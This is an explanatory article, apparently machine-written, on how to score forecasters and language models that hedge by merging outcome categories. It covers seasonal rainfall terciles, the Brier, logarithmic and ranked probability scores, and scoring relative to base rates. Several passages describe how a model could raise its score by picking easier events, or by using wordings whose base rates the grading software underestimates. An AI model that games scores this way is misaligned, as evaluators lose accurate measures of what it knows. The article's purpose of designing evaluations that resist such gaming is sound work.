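# Scoring AI systems that hedge by merging outcome categories

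## What does it mean to hedge by merging categories?

An AI system or human forecaster hedges by merging categories when it names several possible outcomes, or one broad enough to contain several, instead of picking one. For example, a forecaster might give next season's rainfall a 15% chance of being below normal, 40% near normal and 45% above normal. The best single guess, "above normal", has a 45% chance of being right, while "near or above normal" has an 85% chance. The forecaster nearly doubles the chance of being right by not choosing between the two categories, and the grader has to decide how much credit the less specific answer deserves.

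Language models can do the same with facts. *Narrowing the Knowledge Evaluation Gap* (Yona, Aharoni and Geva, 2024) starts from the question of when Barack Obama was born, to which "August 4, 1961" and "1961" are both correct answers. A model that is unsure of the day can give just the year, but often it doesn't. When the researchers repeatedly asked ChatGPT for Mark Bils's birth date, the answers included March 22, May 19 and August 15, all in 1958, which was the correct year. Answering "1958" would have kept the year, on which the samples agreed, and left out the guessed day and month.

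Outcome categories are mutually exclusive possibilities that the evaluator fixes in advance, and exactly one of them turns out to be true. A committed answer names one category, while a merged answer names two or more, or a broader category that contains them, without choosing among them. Whether an answer counts as merged therefore depends on the evaluator's categories as well as the answer's wording. For example, "1961" merges 365 categories if the evaluator is asking for a day, but is committed if the evaluator is asking for a year. The right level of detail also depends on the question. *How to Evaluate your Question Answering System Every Day*, from 2000, lists "1799", "the 18th century" and "the second millennium" as correct answers to when George Washington died, but only the first, and possibly the second, is what the questioner wants. "When did George Washington live?" might call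 for a coarser or finer answer.

If a system keeps merging categories, its answer eventually excludes nothing. The answer "below, near or above normal" cannot be wrong, and neither can "Earth" as Washington's birthplace. An abstention such as "I don't know" also excludes nothing, so it is the extreme case of a merged answer, in which every category is merged.

### Terciles and base rates

"Below", "near" and "above" normal have exact meanings in seasonal forecasting. Forecasters take the rainfall totals for one place and season over a base period, usually 30 years, and set two limits so that a third of those years fall into each of three tercile categories. The US Climate Prediction Center's *seasonal Outlook* puts the driest ten of the 30 years in the bottom category. The International Research Institute for Climate and Society (IRI), at Columbia University, describes "above normal" rainfall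 as an amount one would expect to exceed once every three years, which it points out is more exact than "unusually wet".

The long-run frequencies of the categories are their base rates, which weather forecasters call climatology. Terciles are defined so that each has a base rate of one third, which gives "normal or above" a base rate of two thirds. Someone who knows nothing about the coming season and gives that answer every year will be right about two years in three. Real forecasts depart from the base rates because a model of the atmosphere and ocean indicates that some categories are more likely than usual. The British Met Office's guide *Seasonal forecast calibration* gives an example in which, of 42 runs of its seasonal model, five are below normal, 17 near normal and 20 above. The resulting probabilities of about 12%, 40% and 48% are very close to the ones in the running example.

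### Four ways to merge

Merged answers come in four forms, which give the evaluator different amounts of trouble.

| Form | Seasonal rainfall | Obama's date of birth |
|---|---|---|
| Explicit union | "Normal or above" | "August 4 or August 5, 1961" |
| Broader category | "Not a dry season" | "1961" |
| List of candidates | "Above normal; near normal is another possibility" | "Possible dates: August 4, 1961; August 14, 1961; April 8, 1961" |
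| Vague wording | "Some decent rain at times" | "Around the start of the sixties" |

An explicit union is easy to evaluate in principle, because it names its categories and the evaluator can check whether the outcome falls in one of them. Ellinger and Groh (2026), in *Teaching Language Models to Adapt Answer Granularity to Their Confidence*, trained four language models to give coarser answers when they were unsure. They, however, treated conflicting alternatives of the form "either A or B" as impossible to evaluate, while conceding that such answers can convey useful partial information.

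To grade an answer that gives a broader category, the evaluator needs a map from the broad term to the narrow ones. For dates, the calendar provides this map. Places take more work because a program can't infer from the word "Essex" that Essex is in England, so Ellinger and Groh had to look up each city's region, country and continent in the database Wikidata. For people, there is no agreed hierarchy. Yona and colleagues use the example of who translated the play *Neel Darpan* into English. The answer in their data is Michael Madhusudan Dutta. "An Indian poet" is also correct but coarser, and nobody has counted how many people it covers.

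A list of candidates is a weaker claim than a union, though the two look similar. "August 4 or August 5" means that the true date is one of the two. Someone who lists dates may only be suggesting them for consideration, leaving open that the truth lies elsewhere. The order of the list may also matter, if the writer puts the favourite first. Giving full credit whenever any item matches encourages systems to produce long lists.

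Vague wording is the worst of the four because it maps to no definite set of categories. "Some decent rain at times" fits a wet season, a normal one and many dry ones. The linguist George Lakoff argued in 1973 that ordinary concepts have blurred edges, so membership is a matter of degree, and that the expressions he called hedges serve partly to make things fuzzier or less fuzzy. *Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs* (2026) traces current work on language models back to his account. Blurred edges are harmless in conversation, but in a forecast they let the writer decide after the season which reading was intended. An evaluator has to set exact boundaries for the wording before any score can be meaningful.

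### Two other things called hedging

Hedging can also mean attaching words of doubt to an answer. A forecaster who says "probably above normal" has still chosen one category, and is wrong if the season is near normal. Ellinger and Groh give the example of a model that dates Einstein's birth to "probably March 10, 1879". The reader cannot tell whether the model is unsure of the day, the month or the year. The answer "1879" would show that the doubt is about the day and month, without using any words of doubt.

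Two sentences can also be close in tone but differ in content. For the benchmark in *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?* (2025), five people rated sentences from 0 to 100 for the confidence they convey. "If I recall correctly, it might have been 26 October 2021" drew ratings from 45 to 65. "I cannot confirm the specific day, month, and year for that performance" drew ratings from 25 to 45. The two ranges meet at 45, although the first sentence commits to a single day and the second names none.

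Words of doubt also don't help the reader much in deciding which answers to distrust. In the tests that *Wrong with Confidence* (2026) describes, 75.3% of the models' wrong answers contained no such words. Answers with them were wrong 64.0% of the time, but answers without them were still wrong 40.2% of the time.

Meteorologists have used "hedging" in a technical sense since the 1950s. Allan Murphy and Edward Epstein applied it to probability forecasts in a 1967 paper, where a forecaster hedges by reporting a probability that differs from the one they believe. Jolliffe's *Playing the score* compares this with the everyday sense of covering one's bets, in which a forecast allows for more than one conflicting possibility. Merging categories is hedging in the everyday sense. Jolliffe also quotes two maxims from the 1967 paper that are in tension. The first is that meteorologists should report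 their true beliefs and not hedge, and the second is that a meteorologist who faces a particular scoring system "can, and should, be expected to" hedge for the best possible score. Both are plausible, and the way to satisfy both is to choose a scoring system in which hedging cannot improve the score.

Whether a merged answer is hedging in Murphy and Epstein's sense depends on what the evaluator asked for. *Equitability Revisited* (Hogan, Ferro and colleagues, 2010) reports Jolliffe's argument that a forecaster's beliefs are practically always probabilities, so any flat yes or no already differs from what the forecaster believes. By that standard, a forecaster who gives "above normal" a 45% chance and answers only "above normal" is also hedging. The remedy the paper describes, from 1985 work by Murphy and Harald Daan, is a directive, which is a stated rule for turning probabilities into a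 categorical answer. A score is consistent with a directive if following the directive gives the best expected score.

Whether a merged answer is a hedge can't be judged from its wording alone, because it also depends on the directive and the forecaster's beliefs. Suppose a forecaster gives "below" a probability of 0.15, "normal" 0.40 and "above" 0.45. If the directive is "name the smallest set of categories that you think has at least an 80% chance of containing the outcome", the forecaster should say "normal or above" and is not hedging, since no single category and no other pair reaches 80%. If the directive is "name the most probable category", a forecaster who still says "normal or above" because the grader is known to accept any answer that contains the outcome is hedging. The same answer is also a hedge under the 80% directive if the forecaster privately gives "above" an 85% chance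 on its own, since "above" would then be the smallest set that qualifies. A forecaster with the original beliefs who reports "an 85% chance of normal or above" is not hedging, because those beliefs imply exactly 85%.

### Scoring stated probabilities

A score that hedging cannot improve is easiest to find when the forecaster states probabilities. A scoring rule turns a forecast and an outcome into a number. It is proper if forecasters get their best expected score by reporting the probabilities they believe, and strictly proper if no other report does as well. The expected score is the average over possible outcomes, weighted by the forecaster's own probabilities. *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation* (Gneiting and Raftery, 2005) sets out the general theory. The two best-known strictly proper rules are the Brier score and the logarithmic score.

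Write r₁, r₂ and r₃ for the reported probabilities of the three categories. Let o be 1 for the category that occurs and 0 for the other two. Then:

Brier score = (r₁ − o₁)² + (r₂ − o₂)² + (r₃ − o₃)²

Logarithmic score = log of the probability reported for the category that occurs

Lower Brier scores and higher logarithmic scores are better. For yes-or-no events, many authors count only one of the two squared differences, which halves the Brier score and changes nothing else. If the forecaster reports 0.15, 0.40 and 0.45 and the season turns out wet, the Brier score is 0.15² + 0.40² + 0.55² = 0.485. The logarithmic score, using natural logarithms, is log 0.45, or about −0.80.

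To see why truthful reporting is best under the Brier score, write b₁, b₂ and b₃ for the believed probabilities. Multiplying out the squares and averaging over the outcomes gives an expected score of Σr² − 2Σrb + 1, where each sum runs over the three categories. That rearranges to:

Expected Brier score = (1 − Σb²) + Σ(r − b)²

The report does not affect the first part. The second part is the squared distance between report and belief, which is zero only when the two match. In the running example the first part is 0.615, so a truthful forecaster expects a score of 0.615. A forecaster who shades the numbers to 0.05, 0.40 and 0.55 to sound more decisive expects 0.635, and one who falls back on the base rates of a third each expects 0.667. The logarithmic score ranks the three reports in the same order, with expected scores of −1.01, −1.08 and −1.10.

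Not every sensible-looking score has this property. Jolliffe and Stephenson show in *Proper Scores for Probability Forecasts Can Never Be Equitable* that a linear score, which takes the absolute difference between probability and outcome without squaring it, does not. Someone who believes "normal or above" has an 85% chance and reports 85% expects a penalty of 0.255. Claiming certainty reduces the expected penalty to 0.15. Under the linear score, rounding a probability to 0 or 1, whichever is nearer, always lowers the expected penalty, unless the probability is exactly one half.

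A single average score combines calibration and sharpness, which matter separately for merged answers. Calibration is the agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. The Met Office's *Reliability and sharpness diagrams* explains that events forecast at 25% should happen 25% of the time. In its illustrative example, events forecast at 65% happen closer to 55% of the time, so those forecasts are overconfident. Sharpness is how far the forecast probabilities depart from the base rates, and it does not depend on the outcomes. A forecaster who says "one third each" every season is calibrated but has no sharpness. Gneiting and Raftery describe the aim of probabilistic forecasting as maximizing sharpness while staying calibrated.

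Merging categories makes calibration easy. "A two-thirds chance of normal or above", repeated every year, is calibrated as long as the climate holds steady, but it gives no information beyond the definition of a tercile. "A 100% chance of below, near or above normal" is calibrated whatever happens. The 85% in the running example gives some information, because it is 18 points above the base rate for that pair of categories, but it leaves out how the 85% splits between near and above.

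### The evaluator's problem

The formulas above need a probability for each category, but most merged answers come without probabilities. An evaluator who has only the words "normal or above" might mark the answer right whenever it includes the outcome. Under the beliefs in the running example, the expected mark is then 0.45 for "above", 0.85 for "normal or above" and 1.00 for naming all three categories, so the least informative answer has the highest expected mark. If the evaluator instead accepts only a single specific answer, then on a question that asks for a full date, "1961" and "1975" get the same mark even if one of them is the right year. A model that can give the right year but not the day then maximizes its expected mark by making up a day.

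Ellinger and Groh's results show how much merging categories can change a model's score. They asked models for the birth and death dates of well-known people, then made the existing answers less specific, without any retraining. Reducing the answers of Ministral 3 3B, a small language model, to at most the year raised its accuracy from 38% to 75%. Much of its measured error came from answers with the right year but the wrong day or month, so a grader who sees only the 38% underrates the model. For the still smaller LFM2.5-1.2B, they reduced the answers to the century, and accuracy rose from 14% to 87%. But few people who ask when somebody was born would be content with the century. A merged answer is more likely to be true than a specific one but tells the user less, and a score has to account for both.

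## Why does a proper scoring rule fail when the model chooses the category?

A forecaster asked for probabilities can still hedge if it also chooses which event to forecast. Under a strictly proper scoring rule, a forecaster maximizes its expected score for a given event by reporting its true probability. The rule doesn't reward choosing an informative event, so the forecaster can get an excellent score by choosing one that is easy to predict and reporting its true probability.

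A language model chooses the category whenever an evaluator asks it to answer in its own words and then state its confidence in that answer. The evaluator scores the stated confidence against whether the answer is correct, so the model's wording determines which event is scored. Suppose a model is 60% sure that Obama was born on August 4, 1961, and 99% sure that he was born in the 1960s. If it reports its confidence truthfully, its expected Brier score (lower is better) is 0.24 for the date and about 0.01 for the decade. The model therefore gets a better expected score by giving the decade, even if the user wanted the date.

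The same thing happens with the rainfall forecast, where the forecaster names an event and gives its probability P. If the evaluator counts only one of the two squared differences, a truthful forecaster expects a Brier score of P(1 − P)² + (1 − P)P², which simplifies to P(1 − P). That is 0.2475 for "above", 0.1275 for "normal or above" and 0 for all three categories together. Accuracy ranks the three answers in the same order, so both measures favor the last one, which gives no information about rainfall.

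This is consistent with the proof that the Brier score is proper. The expected score is (1 − Σb²) + Σ(r − b)², where b is the model's belief and r is its report for each category. The report affects only the second term, but the choice of categories also affects the first. Merging two categories with probabilities b₁ and b₂ lowers the first term by 2b₁b₂, which is 0.36 for "normal" and "above". The expected score therefore falls from 0.615 to 0.255. The latter is twice 0.1275 because this version of the score adds the squared differences for both remaining categories.

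Gneiting and Raftery define propriety for a given set of possible outcomes, and their inequality compares forecasts over that one set. They also note that competing forecasters' scores are directly comparable only if they cover exactly the same situations. Wang, Wu and Zeevi (2026), in *Adaptive Querying with AI Persona Priors*, explain that, in general, a truthful forecaster's expected score is minus the uncertainty of whatever is being forecast. They use this relationship to choose which survey questions to ask a person. Because they fix the prediction target in advance, a better expected score means that the survey answers were informative. If the forecaster could change the target, a better score might only mean that the new target was easier to predict.

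### Easy questions

Merging categories doesn't always improve the Brier score. The expected score, P(1 − P), is small when P is near 0 or 1, so a forecaster does best by choosing an event that is almost certain to happen or almost certain not to. "Below normal, 15%" scores exactly the same as "normal or above, 85%", since they are the same forecast in different words. Merging "below" with "normal" gives an event with a 55% chance, which is expected to score no better than "above" alone. A very narrow event can also score well. A forecaster who gives a 0.1% chance to exactly 312 millimetres of rain expects a score of about 0.001.

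Human forecasters face a similar incentive when they can choose which questions to answer. Sempere and Lawsen (2021), in *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms*, show that a forecaster with an average Brier score of p(1 − p) should skip every question whose probability lies between p and 1 − p, even if they know the probability exactly. For example, someone with an average of 0.16 should skip everything between 20% and 80%. They should therefore skip "above normal" at 45% but could answer "normal or above" at 85%. A forecast of 45% would worsen their average whatever the weather did, because its best possible score is 0.45², or about 0.20. Merkle, Steyvers and colleagues (2017), in *A neglected dimension of good forecasting judgment*, also note that proper scoring rules evaluate only the reported forecasts, not the choice of questions. The problem is worse for a model that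 writes its own answers, because it can replace the evaluator's hard question with an easy one.

The extreme case occurs in *TruthfulQA* (2021), a benchmark that tests whether language models repeat common human falsehoods. It counts "No comment" as a true answer, so a model that gave this answer to every question would be rated perfectly truthful. For this reason, the benchmark also measures informativeness.

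### Why merging always helps under the logarithmic score

Under the logarithmic score, merging never hurts a truthful forecaster and nearly always helps. Let E be the merged category and P(E) its probability, which is the sum of the probabilities of the categories inside it. The probability of any category inside E is P(E) times the probability of that category given that E occurs. Taking logarithms turns this product into a sum. Averaging over the outcomes then gives the chain rule for entropy:

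H(all categories) = H(after merging) + P(E) × H(inside E)

Here H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty equal to a truthful forecaster's expected logarithmic score with the sign reversed. With base-2 logarithms, the unit is the bit, and a fair coin toss has an entropy of one bit. Good (1992), in *Rational Decisions*, a reprint of a 1951 lecture, already mentions a connection between information theory and encouraging people to make accurate probability estimates.

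Merging therefore raises the expected score by P(E) × H(inside E). Entropy is never negative, so merging never lowers the expected score. The gain is zero only if the forecaster knows which category inside E would occur, or gives E zero probability. Any coarser set of categories is the result of one or more merges, so the proof covers it too.

In the running example, the full three-category forecast has an expected score of −1.46 bits. If the forecaster reports only the probability of "normal or above" against "below", the expected score rises to −0.61 bits. The difference is 0.85 × 0.9975, or about 0.85 bits. If the season isn't dry, the forecaster thinks the chances of normal and above are about 47% and 53%, which is nearly a coin toss. After merging, the forecaster is no longer scored on which of the two occurs. Merging all three categories raises the expected score to 0, the highest possible.

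### Fixing the categories in advance

The simplest fix is for the evaluator to choose the categories and require a probability for each one. The forecaster must then split the 85% between normal and above, and truthful reporting again gives it the best expected score.

If a forecaster still gives only "85% for normal or above", the evaluator can split the 85% according to the base rates. Normal and above have equal base rates, so each gets 0.425, and the evaluator scores the forecast as 0.15, 0.425, 0.425. Because the scoring rule is strictly proper, the resulting forecast can't have a better expected score than the forecaster's real beliefs, and it has an equal one only if those beliefs split the 85% evenly. Here the expected Brier score is 0.61625 instead of 0.615.

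*Aligned Textual Scoring Rules* (2025) does something similar for written text. Its example is a peer review of a homework proof by induction. A reference review determines the points to score, such as whether the base case is correct, and the reviewer being scored doesn't choose them. If the reviewer expresses no view on a point, the rule uses the prior probability for that point, so leaving out a hard point doesn't remove it from the score.

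Evaluators can accidentally undo this repair by adding a second measure that accepts several categories. *Minimal Superior Penalties* (2026) considers a proper score with an extra penalty for when the forecast's most probable category turns out wrong. If several categories tie for most probable and the evaluator counts all of them as the forecaster's answer, a forecast of one third each never incurs the penalty. In the running example with the Brier score, reporting one third each instead of one's real beliefs worsens the expected score by only 0.052, while the truthful forecaster has a 55% chance of incurring the penalty. The uninformative forecast therefore does better in expectation if the penalty is above about 0.094. The paper's remedy is a tie-breaking rule that always picks a single category.

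### Scoring relative to the base rates

Fixed categories are hard to use if there are too many possible answers to list. Another fix is to let the forecaster choose the event, but score the forecast probability relative to the event's base rate. If event E occurs, the forecaster scores log(P(E)/m(E)), where P(E) is the forecast probability and m(E) is the base rate. If E doesn't occur, the same formula applies to the complement, "not E". Naming all three rainfall categories now scores log(1/1), which is 0, and repeating the base rates every season also scores 0. To get a positive score, the forecaster has to know something that isn't in the base rates.

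To see that merging no longer pays, factor both the believed probabilities and the base rates in the way that gave the chain rule for entropy. The result is a chain rule for divergence:

D(all categories) = D(after merging) + P(E) × D(inside E)

D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the believed distribution and the base rates, which is the average of log(believed probability/base rate) under the believed probabilities. It is also the truthful forecaster's expected score under this repair. Merging lowers that score by P(E) × D(inside E). Divergence is never negative, so merging can't raise the expected score, and it leaves it unchanged only if the forecaster's beliefs inside E have the same proportions as the base rates.

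The table shows every way of merging in the running example. All figures are expected logarithmic scores in bits, averaged over the forecaster's beliefs.

| What the forecaster gives probabilities for | Truthful forecaster | Someone reporting the base rates | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below, normal and above separately | −1.458 | −1.585 | 0.127 |
| "Normal or above" against "below" | −0.610 | −0.735 | 0.125 |
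| "Above" against "below or normal" | −0.993 | −1.035 | 0.042 |
| "Normal" against "below or above" | −0.971 | −0.985 | 0.014 |
| All three merged | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Merging categories also makes the task easier for someone who knows only the base rates, so subtracting that person's score removes the advantage and leaves the forecaster's own information. Nearly all of that information is that a dry season is unlikely, and very little of it separates normal from above, so "normal or above" keeps 0.125 of the 0.127 bits.

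The committed answer scores worse. It gives "above" a 45% chance without dividing the rest between the other two categories, and it scores only 0.042 bits because it leaves out that "below" is much less likely than "normal". An evaluator who always prefers the narrower answer would get this case wrong.

Merging loses more information when the forecaster knows more. If the beliefs were 0.15, 0.15 and 0.70, the full forecast would earn 0.404 bits, but "normal or above" would still earn only 0.125, so merging would lose more than two thirds of the information.

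These are averages, and in a single season the merged forecast can come out ahead. It scores 0.35 bits whether the season is near normal or wet, while the full forecast scores 0.26 if the season is near normal and 0.43 if it is wet. The expected difference is only 0.002 bits, so it would take well over a thousand independent forecasts for the difference to reach even one standard error. In practice no one could tell the two forecasters apart by their scores, but this wouldn't matter much because they convey almost the same information.

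### Betting at fair odds

The relative score can be interpreted as a bet. Mason (2012), in *Seasonal and longer-range forecasts*, imagines an investor who divides their money among the categories in proportion to the forecast probabilities. A bookmaker pays fair odds based on the base rates, so with terciles a winning stake returns three times its value. The investor profits if the forecast probability of the category that occurs was above one third.

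With $100 and the full forecast, the investor puts $15 on below, $40 on normal and $45 on above, and ends the season with $45, $120 or $135. With the merged forecast, the investor puts $15 on below and $85 on "normal or above", and ends with $45 or $127.50. The merged bet pays one and a half times the stake because "normal or above" happens two years in three. Someone who bets on all three categories together gets back $100.

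The relative logarithmic score is the logarithm of the factor by which the money grows. An expected score of 0.127 bits corresponds to long-run growth of about 9.2% a season, and 0.125 bits to about 9.1%. Mason calls this growth rate the effective interest rate. In his fictional ten-year example, $100 shrinks to $53.57, a loss of about 6.1% a year.

The plain logarithmic score corresponds to a bookmaker who returns only the winning stake, whatever the event. An investor who split $100 according to the full forecast would be left with $15, $40 or $45. The only way to keep the whole $100 would be to bet it on something certain, so it makes sense to merge all the outcomes into one category.

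Mason has also used fair odds to value IRI's real seasonal forecasts for 1997 to 2017. He classifies rainfall returns, using only the best season at each place, as "fair" at 5–10% and "moderate" above 10%. The forecaster in the running example would rate as "fair".

However, the evaluator has to average the logarithms, not the percentage returns. Under the beliefs in the example, putting all the money on "above" has an expected return of 35%, compared with 15.5% for spreading it according to those beliefs, but it loses everything in 55% of seasons. Mason notes that an interest rate averaged across locations isn't proper. Averaging it this way would encourage forecasters to exaggerate.

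### Who sets the base rates?

Seasonal forecasters agree on a base period and take the base rates from it. Free-text answers often have no such record, so someone has to decide how likely "in the 1960s" or "an Indian poet" was before the model answered. That decision can't be left to the model, because it could make its score arbitrarily high by setting this probability, m(E), close to zero.

Merging categories never raises a forecaster's expected score, even if the base rates are inaccurate, because the chain rule for divergence holds for any probability distribution m that the evaluator fixes in advance. But inaccurate base rates do give forecasters credit for knowing about the evaluator's mistake. Suppose the climate has become wetter since the base period, and the three categories now occur 20%, 30% and 50% of the time. Someone who repeats those frequencies every year scores about 0.10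 bits a season, more than three quarters of what the forecaster in the running example scores, without knowing anything about the coming season. Mason warns that forecasts can score well just by consistently favouring the direction of a trend, and suggests a more recent base period as one remedy.

*Logarithmic Market Scoring Rules for Modular Combinatorial Information Aggregation* (Hanson, 2007) describes a scheme in which a patron pays for such mistakes. The patron publishes starting probabilities. Forecasters then take turns replacing the current probabilities with their own, and each receives the score of their report minus the score of the previous one. With the logarithmic rule, the first forecaster's payment equals a score relative to base rates, with the patron's probabilities as the base rates. The payments add up to the score of the last report minus the score of the patron's probabilities.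 The patron minimizes the expected payments by starting from their honest beliefs, and so has a reason to set the probabilities carefully. A benchmark's designer doesn't pay for errors in this way. Hanson also proves that, when there are three or more outcomes, only the logarithmic rule lets someone bet on one event without changing probabilities that the bet isn't about. A bet on "normal or above" keeps the ratio of normal to above the same, which gives 0.425 each, as does filling in the split from the base rates.

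Ellinger and Groh had to choose base rates to grade their models' coarser answers. For dates, they assumed that every day in a 1,000-year window was equally likely, and gave each correct answer credit proportional to the logarithm of the factor by which it narrowed the window. An exact day gets 1, the year about 0.54, the decade 0.36 and the century 0.18. With a 100-year window, the year would get 0.44 and the century nothing. Neither window is wrong, but the choice changes how much credit a model loses by giving only the year. For places, they averaged the number of matching cities over all countries, so every correct country gets the same credit, and naming a country with many cities in the data gets more than its base rate justifies.

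For longer free text, base rates have to be estimated automatically. Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *CORE*, studied scores that split a text into separate claims and count the share that a source supports. A text that repeats "Biden is a human" ten times can get a perfect score. They instead weight each claim by −log of its probability given some "bleached" claims, which are true of almost anyone the text could be about, such as "is a person" or "breathes", and use the weights to help select which claims to count. Users can write the bleached claims themselves or have a language model produce them, and the base rates depend partly on that choice. For example, "is a football player" is informative about a person, but not if the question has already called them a footballer.

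A more serious problem with automatic estimates is that they may not add up. *CORE* uses a model that estimates the probability of each claim separately, so its figure for "born in the 1960s" need not equal the sum of its figures for the ten years. The proof that merging can't give an advantage depends on base rates that do add up. If an evaluator's software gave "normal or above" a base rate of 0.5 instead of two thirds, the merged forecast in the running example would score 0.478 bits, nearly four times as much as the full forecast. A model in training could learn to use wordings whose base rates the software underestimates.

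Taking the base rates from the answers being scored can also make the score reward hedging again. Jolliffe and Stephenson explain that the Brier skill score, which divides the forecaster's score by that of a reference forecast, stays proper if the base rate comes from other data but not if it comes from the same sample. When answers are merged, even the relative logarithmic score has this problem. In the extreme case of a sample with one season, the category that occurred has a base rate of 1, as does any merged category that contains it. The score is then just log P(E), and merging raises it as much as it did before the base-rate correction.

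An evaluator can avoid both problems by using outside data to assign base rates only to the most specific answers, then adding these up to get the base rate of any broader answer. This works for dates and for places on a fixed list, but for "an Indian poet" someone must first decide who counts as an Indian poet and how likely each of them was to be the answer.

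## How does the ranked probability score treat a merged answer?

The Brier and logarithmic scores ignore the order of the categories. Suppose two forecasters each give "below" a 25% chance. One puts the remaining 75% on "normal" and the other on "above", and the season turns out dry. *Performance Metrics for Probabilistic Ordinal Classifiers* (Galdran, 2023) uses the same numbers to show that both scores rate these forecasts equally, although the forecaster who favoured "normal" was closer.

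Edward Epstein, Murphy's co-author on the 1967 hedging paper, published the ranked probability score (RPS) for ordered categories in 1969. Murphy analysed it in several papers over the next two years. In 1970 he recommended that forecasters of ordered events use it at least in addition to the Brier score.

The RPS compares cumulative probabilities. A cumulative probability is the chance that the outcome falls in a given category or any lower one. With three categories, and the same r and o as before:

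RPS = (r₁ − o₁)² + (r₁ + r₂ − o₁ − o₂)²

A lower score is better. A term for the top category would always be zero, since the probabilities and the outcomes both add up to 1. With more categories, there is one squared term for each boundary between neighbouring categories. Some authors divide the total by the number of boundaries, which halves it for three categories.

Each term of the RPS is the Brier score of a yes-or-no forecast about a merged category, counting only one of the two squared differences. One term scores "normal or above" against "below", and the other scores "above" against "below or normal". So the merged answer in the running example already provides one of the two forecasts used to compute the RPS.

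The RPS is therefore strictly proper for the same reason as the Brier score. If B is the believed cumulative probability at a boundary and R the reported one, the expected term is B(1 − B) + (R − B)². Adding up the boundaries gives:

Expected RPS = ΣB(1 − B) + Σ(R − B)²

The forecaster's report affects only the second sum, which is zero only if every reported cumulative probability matches the believed one. The individual category probabilities then match too, because each is the difference between two cumulative ones. Tippett, Barnston and Robertson (2006) derive the equivalent result for rainfall terciles in *Estimation of seasonal precipitation tercile-based categorical probabilities from ensembles*. In the running example, the believed cumulative probabilities are 0.15 and 0.55, so a truthful forecaster expects a score of 0.1275 + 0.2475 = 0.375.

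### Turning words into probabilities

A merged answer has no RPS until someone turns it into a probability for each category. For "an 85% chance of normal or above", splitting the 85% evenly between the two categories, as before, raises the expected score only from 0.375 to 0.3756.

A forecast that says only "normal or above" leaves the evaluator much more to interpret. The most literal reading is that a dry season is impossible and the other two categories are equally likely. The table compares this reading with other forecasts, using the beliefs in the running example.

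| Forecast | Below | Normal | Above | Expected RPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full beliefs | 0.15 | 0.40 | 0.45 | 0.375 |
| "85% chance of normal or above", split evenly | 0.15 | 0.425 | 0.425 | 0.376 |
| "Normal or above", read literally | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.400 |
| Base rates | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.422 |
| "Below or above", read literally | 0.50 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.500 |
| "Normal" | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.600 |
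| "Above" | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.700 |

The literal reading costs 0.025 compared with the full beliefs. Of that, 0.0225 comes from giving a dry season no chance at all, and only 0.0025 from failing to separate normal from above. In other words, the forecaster loses points for sounding too sure of the pair, and hardly any for being vague within it. (The logarithmic score would be harsher still. Under the literal reading, a single dry season makes the average infinitely bad, whereas the RPS for that season is 1.25.)

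This makes the literal reading a poor choice for less confident forecasters. Suppose a forecaster gives "normal or above" a 75% chance, split evenly between the two. The base rate is 67%, so this is useful information. Reporting those beliefs in full gives an expected score of 0.422, against 0.431 for the base rates, but the merged answer read literally gives 0.500. When normal and above are equally likely, the merged answer beats the base rates only if the forecaster is more than five-sixths sure of it.

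Splitting the merged answer by the forecaster's own ratio of normal to above, about 47 to 53, gives 0.404 in the running example, slightly worse than the even split. Both splits reassign the 15% the forecaster gave to "below". Because the ranked probability score counts distance, it worsens least when all of that 15% goes to the adjacent category, "normal".

An evaluator also can't tell from the words which probabilities the forecaster had in mind. *On the visualization, verification and recalibration of ternary probabilistic forecasts* (Jupp, Lowe and colleagues, 2012) describes the map labels used by EUROBRISA, a project on seasonal forecasts for South America. A place is labelled "wet or normal" if one of those categories has a probability above 40% and the other is above a third. The running example gets this label, and so do the forecasts (0, 0.34, 0.66) and (0.25, 0.34, 0.41). If the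 evaluator sees only the label and reads it literally, the forecaster's expected score is 0.250 under the first set of beliefs and 0.500 under the second. Forecasting the base rates would have an expected score of 0.442 under either set. An evaluator can reduce the guesswork by prescribing probabilities for each label in advance, as seasonal forecasters have done.

Another option is to leave the split open. Mitchell and Ferro study forecasts with imprecise probabilities, and note that, as far as they knew, research on forecast verification had always assumed precise ones. If "normal or above" permits any split between the two categories, its expected RPS in the running example could be anything from 0.3975 to 0.700, which is the score for "above" alone. An evaluator who needs one number still has to choose it from that range.

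The same conversion works for dates if the categories are years. Suppose a model's answer is that Obama was born "in the 1960s", and the evaluator spreads the probability evenly over the ten years. The true year is 1961, so the RPS is 2.05, about the same as for naming a single year that is off by two. "The 1900s", spread over a hundred years, scores about 9.7. But the score for the decade depends on where the true year falls within it. The same answer would score 0.85 for someone born in 1965 and 2.85 for someone born in 1960, even though it is equally correct for both.

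### Why the middle category wins

One surprise in the table is that "normal" scores better than "above", the likeliest category. Krüger (2026), in *A Kernel Score Perspective on Forecast Disagreement and the Linear Pool*, treats the RPS as one of a family of scores with a common formula, which makes this easier to see. Counting each step between neighbouring categories as a distance of 1, the formula is:

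RPS = average distance from the forecast to the outcome − half the average distance between two independent draws from the forecast

The second part is a discount for spreading the forecast across categories. A committed answer has no spread and gets no discount, so its RPS is the number of categories by which it misses. "Normal" can miss by only one category, which happens 60% of the time, so its average RPS is 0.60. "Above" misses by one category 40% of the time and by two 15% of the time, for an average of 0.70.

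Switching from "normal" to "above" moves the answer one step closer to the outcome with probability 0.45 and one step further away with probability 0.55. In general, the best committed answer under the RPS is the median category, where the cumulative probability passes one half. With terciles, that is "normal" unless one of the outer categories has more than a 50% chance.

Seasonal forecasts rarely go that high. *Seasonal Verification Part 3*, a post on the climate website of the US agency NOAA, reports that the Climate Prediction Center's probabilities in temperature forecasts from 1995 to 2014 were mostly between 30% and 50%, with few above 60%. If the center's forecasters had to name one category and wanted to minimize their RPS, they would say "normal" most of the time, whichever way the odds leaned. That answer would be a hedge even though it names a single category. An evaluator who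 wants the most likely category should count correct answers instead, because the RPS is consistent with a different directive, "name the median category".

If forecasters may merge, the literal "normal or above" does better than either committed answer in the running example. The best answer depends only on the chance of a wet season. "Above" has the best expected score if that chance is over 75%, "normal" if it is under 25%, and the merged answer in between. This is a fairly sensible rule for a forecaster who isn't allowed to give numbers.

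### Merging categories that are not neighbours

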